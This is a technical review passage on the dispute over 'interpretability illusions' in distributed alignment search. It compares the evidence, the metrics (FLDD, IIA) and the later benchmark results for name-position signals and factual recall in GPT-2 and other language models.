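The most useful change is in an appendix, where Makelov and colleagues state a testable hypothesis. They propose that some trained language models have directions in their MLP layers where patching along the full direction strongly shifts the model towards the source's answer, but patching along only its rowspace part does so much less. This is nearly the definition that Wu and colleagues formulated, but it applies only to MLP layers in trained transformers, so a toy network cannot refute it. Makelov and colleagues add only that the rest of the direction may be dormant. A researcher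 could accept the hypothesis and still reject the word "illusion", because the hypothesis describes the effects of two patches without settling which coordinates are right. It also requires the full patch to have a strong effect, and Wu and colleagues doubt that the effect in layer 8 was strong enough.

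## What do the experiments show about name position in GPT-2?

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. They argue that the effect in layer 8 was too weak to count as a discovery, that part of the supporting analysis was only correlational, and that a second experiment, on factual recall, was poorly designed. They then ran their own search for name position in GPT-2 small.

### Is the effect in layer 8 large enough to matter?

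Patching along the suspect MLP direction gave a fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) of 46.7% but changed the answer in only 4.2% of runs, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Wu and colleagues consider the second figure decisive and read it as a failure to find any relevant structure. GPT-2 small does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and several of them had earlier found IIA values of around 85% in Alpaca, a larger language model, even on unfamiliar inputs.

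They add that FLDD can be large even when behaviour does not change at all. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025. If the other name has all the remaining probability, the logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01. FLDD is then 50%, although the answer is the same and the probabilities have barely changed.

GPT-2 small strongly favors the right name on this task. On the test sentences of Makelov and colleagues, the logit difference averages about 3.3, which makes the right name 27 times as likely as the repeated one. Removing 46.7% of that difference leaves about 1.76, so the right name is still about 6 times as likely. The repeated name's share of the two names' combined probability rises from under 4% to about 15%. This changes the model's output, but not enough to change its typical answer.

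The example does point to a weakness in how FLDD is averaged. Makelov and colleagues define the fraction for each pair of sentences and then take the mean, so a few pairs on which the model was unsure can distort the result. If a patch lowers a logit difference of 0.1 by 1.5, that pair scores 1,500% and adds 15 percentage points to the average of 100 pairs. Dividing the average decrease by the average baseline would avoid the problem.

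The Reply's own results support Makelov and colleagues' answer that patching one component rarely changes the outcome. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on single attention heads in layer 8, every head had an IIA of 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which are known to write the position signal. By the standard Wu and colleagues apply to the MLP layer, those heads would also lack any relevant structure.

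A low IIA therefore does not show that a component is uninvolved. The objection does limit who would be misled, since researchers relying on FLDD might have taken the MLP direction seriously, but those relying on IIA would have dismissed it.

### Correlation and intervention

Wu and colleagues also object to drawing conclusions from how activations are distributed, such as how clearly each part of the MLP direction separates the two name orders. An activation can track a concept closely without affecting what the model does with it. Four of the group had found this when testing explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

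The general point is right, but it does little to weaken the main results in layer 8, which come from interventions that patch the direction, its rowspace part, the whole layer and a layer with random weights. The distributions are the right evidence for a narrower claim, that activations vary a lot along one part of the direction and little along the other. The nullspace part is an example of what Wu and colleagues warn about, because it tracks name position closely but has no effect by itself.

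The objection applies better to Makelov and colleagues' finding that, along the direction both groups regard as good, the S-Inhibition heads write different values for the two name orders. This finding does not show that the differences change the model's answer. The evidence that they do comes from patching and from earlier interventions by Wang and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues do not discuss the random-weights control, which no objection about correlation can explain away.

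### Forty pairs of facts

The experiment on factual recall used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues paired facts that the model recalls correctly, forming 40 pairs, such as the locations of two landmarks, across 8 relations. For each pair, they trained DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that would make the model respond to the base prompt with the source prompt's answer. They patched at the last token of the subject, for example the end of "Eiffel Tower", and repeated the search in different layers.

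The patches often changed the answer outright, so the complaint about FLDD does not apply to them. But patching only the rowspace part of the direction removed the effect, and replacing the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

The experiment also bears on rank-one editing, which changes a fact by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers to an MLP layer's down-projection. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch of the kind used in the experiment, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token. This would explain why edits can work in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

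Wu and colleagues would not endorse this design, for two reasons. First, the high-level program it tests is trivial, because it only returns the source's answer. Second, DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts, and the directions were not tested on other facts, so DAS could overfit completely.

DAS can easily overfit to a single pair because the pair has only one difference Δ between the source and base activations. It can combine the part of Δ that the down-projection erases with whichever direction best promotes the source's answer, even if the erased part means nothing for other facts. The learned directions closely match this construction. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between Δ and the nullspace part of the direction.

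The experiment confirms the mechanism but provides little evidence about DAS as its inventors use it. The conference version partly concedes this by remarking that the effect is strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. The result is still relevant to fact editing, where researchers routinely fit an edit to one fact. The complaint about a trivial program is less convincing. If the MLP layer held the source's answer, replacing the whole layer should transfer it, but that patch failed. The successful direction is therefore a poor guide to what the layer does, which is what Makelov and colleagues set out to show.

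Neither criticism touches the IOI experiment, in which DAS trained on several hundred pairs and faced new names and wording.

### The Reply's search for name position

For their own study, Wu and colleagues trained DAS on 200 pairs of sentences, looking for a single direction that controls name position. They used two sentence templates for training and a third for testing. They searched seven locations in every layer at the last word, and scored the results by IIA. The figures for layer 8 were roughly these:

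| Location in layer 8 | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | 11% |
| Output of the attention heads | 48% |
| Input to the MLP layer | 0% |
| Hidden activations of the MLP layer | 4% |
| Output of the MLP layer | 0% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | 69% |

The last figure is close to the 74.8% that Makelov and colleagues found in the same place, and the 4% matches their 4.2%. This agreement is reassuring, but the results aren't fully independent, because Wu and colleagues generated their sentences with the illusion paper's code. The two groups may also have counted successes slightly differently. Makelov and colleagues' preprint counts a success when the model answers with the repeated name. Their conference version requires only that the model give the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one, and both versions report the same figures.

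The rise from 11% to 69% shows that most of the position signal enters the residual stream through the attention heads of layer 8, after a smaller contribution from layer 7. This matches the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which has two S-Inhibition heads in each of these layers.

DAS scores 0% on the MLP layer's input in the table, even though that input contains the position signal, because the layer reads from the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it. Patching the input changes only what the MLP layer computes, while the original signal bypasses the layer and reaches the name movers. IIA therefore measures what a location contributes to the answer, not what information it holds. Wu and colleagues go further than their measurements allow when they conclude that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position. The illusion depends on those activations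 holding the information without passing it on.

The drop from 4% in the hidden activations to 0% in the MLP layer's output also fits the illusion paper's account. The hidden activations can affect the model only through that output, so if the 4% reflected position information that the layer normally passes on, DAS should have been able to find it in the output too. But the gap is only four percentage points, and two subspaces with cancelling effects would produce the same pattern.

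Wu and colleagues also searched for directions at earlier words. Directions at single words scored about zero, and one direction spread across all the earlier words at layer 7 scored 3%. They infer that name position emerges only in layer 8. That inference is hard to reconcile with their own evidence that layer 7 contributes, or with the known circuit, in which the S-Inhibition heads collect the signal from the second mention of the repeated name. The signal at the earlier words may not fit on a single direction, but they did not investigate this.

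### How many heads carry the signal?

Since the search failed on every single head in layer 8, Wu and colleagues joined the outputs of all twelve heads and searched them together, leaving out one head at a time. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) the most, as expected from the known circuit. But these two heads together gave an IIA below 20%, and it kept rising as the researchers added others. They concluded that all the heads in the layer are crucial to carrying the signal.

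This is the most novel claim in their study, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. Patching two heads in layer 8 leaves the S-Inhibition heads in layer 7 unchanged, and these still carry the name position from the base prompt. A score below 20% may mean only that the patch has to outweigh the signal from layer 7.

The joint search also allows the kind of mixing that Makelov and colleagues warned about. Write a direction across two heads as (a, b), where a lies in the first head and b in the second. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between source and base in each head, the patch changes the second head's activation by

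(Δ₁·a + Δ₂·b) b

The patch changes the second head's activation even if that activation is the same along b in source and base, because the difference comes from the first head. An extra head could therefore improve the score even if it normally carries no position information. Patching each head's part of the direction separately would test for this, but Wu and colleagues report neither that test nor a rowspace test.

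A related pattern appears in Wu and colleagues' search for the correct name itself, which begins to emerge at the last word in layer 9. In one location inside the attention block, before the head outputs are mixed, a 20-dimensional DAS subspace scored 13%, while replacing the whole activation scored 0%. Wu and colleagues count this as a new alignment that the older method had missed. They may be right, because replacing a whole activation also transfers other information that can interfere. But the MLP direction became suspect because it, too, succeeded where replacing the whole component failed.

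In that search, their target was again the source's answer, the same target they call uninteresting in the factual recall experiment. But this time they trained on 200 pairs, with 20 possible names.

In the experiments, head 9 in layer 9, the strongest name mover in the known circuit, takes in the position signal more than any other head in that layer and contributes most to producing the right name. But it scored 0% by itself, and matching the best result took up to 11 heads.

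The best-supported finding, which DAS adds to the known circuit, is that much of the position signal lies along a single direction in the 768-dimensional residual stream by the end of layer 8. The same direction also works on sentences with a new template. This is good evidence that name position is a causal variable at that point in GPT-2 small, but it comes from one small model doing one task, with a single template held out for testing.

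### Later tests of DAS

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied name position again in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained DAS on far more data, about 30,000 examples, and gave it 32 dimensions. They searched only the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads for two variables, the position and the identity of the repeated name.

Although Geiger had co-written the Reply's defence of IIA, the benchmark scores this task by logits. Mueller and colleagues first measured how the logit difference changes when the heads receive a reversed position signal, a reversed name signal or both, and fitted the formula

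logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name

Each signal is 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed. The formula predicts a difference of 2.82 without any intervention and −1.19 when only position is reversed. A method's score is the mean squared error between the predicted and actual differences, so changing the difference too much or too little increases the error. Changing it too much would improve the FLDD score and leave IIA unaffected.

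| Method | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Selecting individual dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Selecting principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Replacing whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS performed best, but for position it barely beat selecting individual dimensions. An error of 2.20 means a typical miss of about 1.5 logits, compared with a predicted change of about 4 when position is reversed.

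The whole-head results are more informative about the dispute. Replacing three heads together (3 and 9 in layer 7, and 6 in layer 8) predicted the effect of position almost as well as DAS did, whereas replacing single heads gave errors between 5.81 and 12.03. So several heads share the signal, as Wu and colleagues argued, but a few known heads account for much of it. Replacing whole heads works, unlike replacing the whole layer 8 MLP, so the position signal in the heads does not depend on a specially chosen direction.

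On the benchmark's other tasks, DAS usually had the best average score. One variable, the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, resembled name position. For this variable in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, DAS reached an average IIA of 77% across layers and 93% in the best layer, compared with 44% and 77% for replacing the full vector.

DAS did much worse at finding a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues tested it in Llama 3.1 on pairs of sums in which the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer, and it seemed to find the variable. It failed completely on random pairs, so it had probably found the tens digit instead. A good score can therefore mislead even without a dormant pathway, if the test pairs do not separate the intended variable from another one.

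The benchmark has since become a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only team to enter the section on causal variables made significant gains, partly by transforming the activations non-linearly instead of rotating them as DAS does. More flexible methods also make high scores easier to obtain. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2025 result that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if the method may use any transformation.

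*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests the illusion more directly, using models with deliberately planted hidden pathways. The researchers looked only at patches that produced the expected answer, so a weak effect cannot explain their results. When the planted pathways were visible in the activity of individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a gender task worked mainly through those pathways. DAS often succeeded even when the researchers barred it from the subspace the model actually used.

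Measuring how far a patched activation lay from normal ones did not detect these cases, and on the gender task such measures did worse than chance. A patch along a learned direction never moves the activation further than the full difference between source and base, which Tanyel and Ayvaz offer as a reason why the size of the shift is a poor guide.

Penalising DAS for producing abnormal activations in layers after the patch worked better. In GPT-2, this reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. Because the researchers planted the pathways, these figures do not show how often DAS uses dormant pathways in ordinary models.
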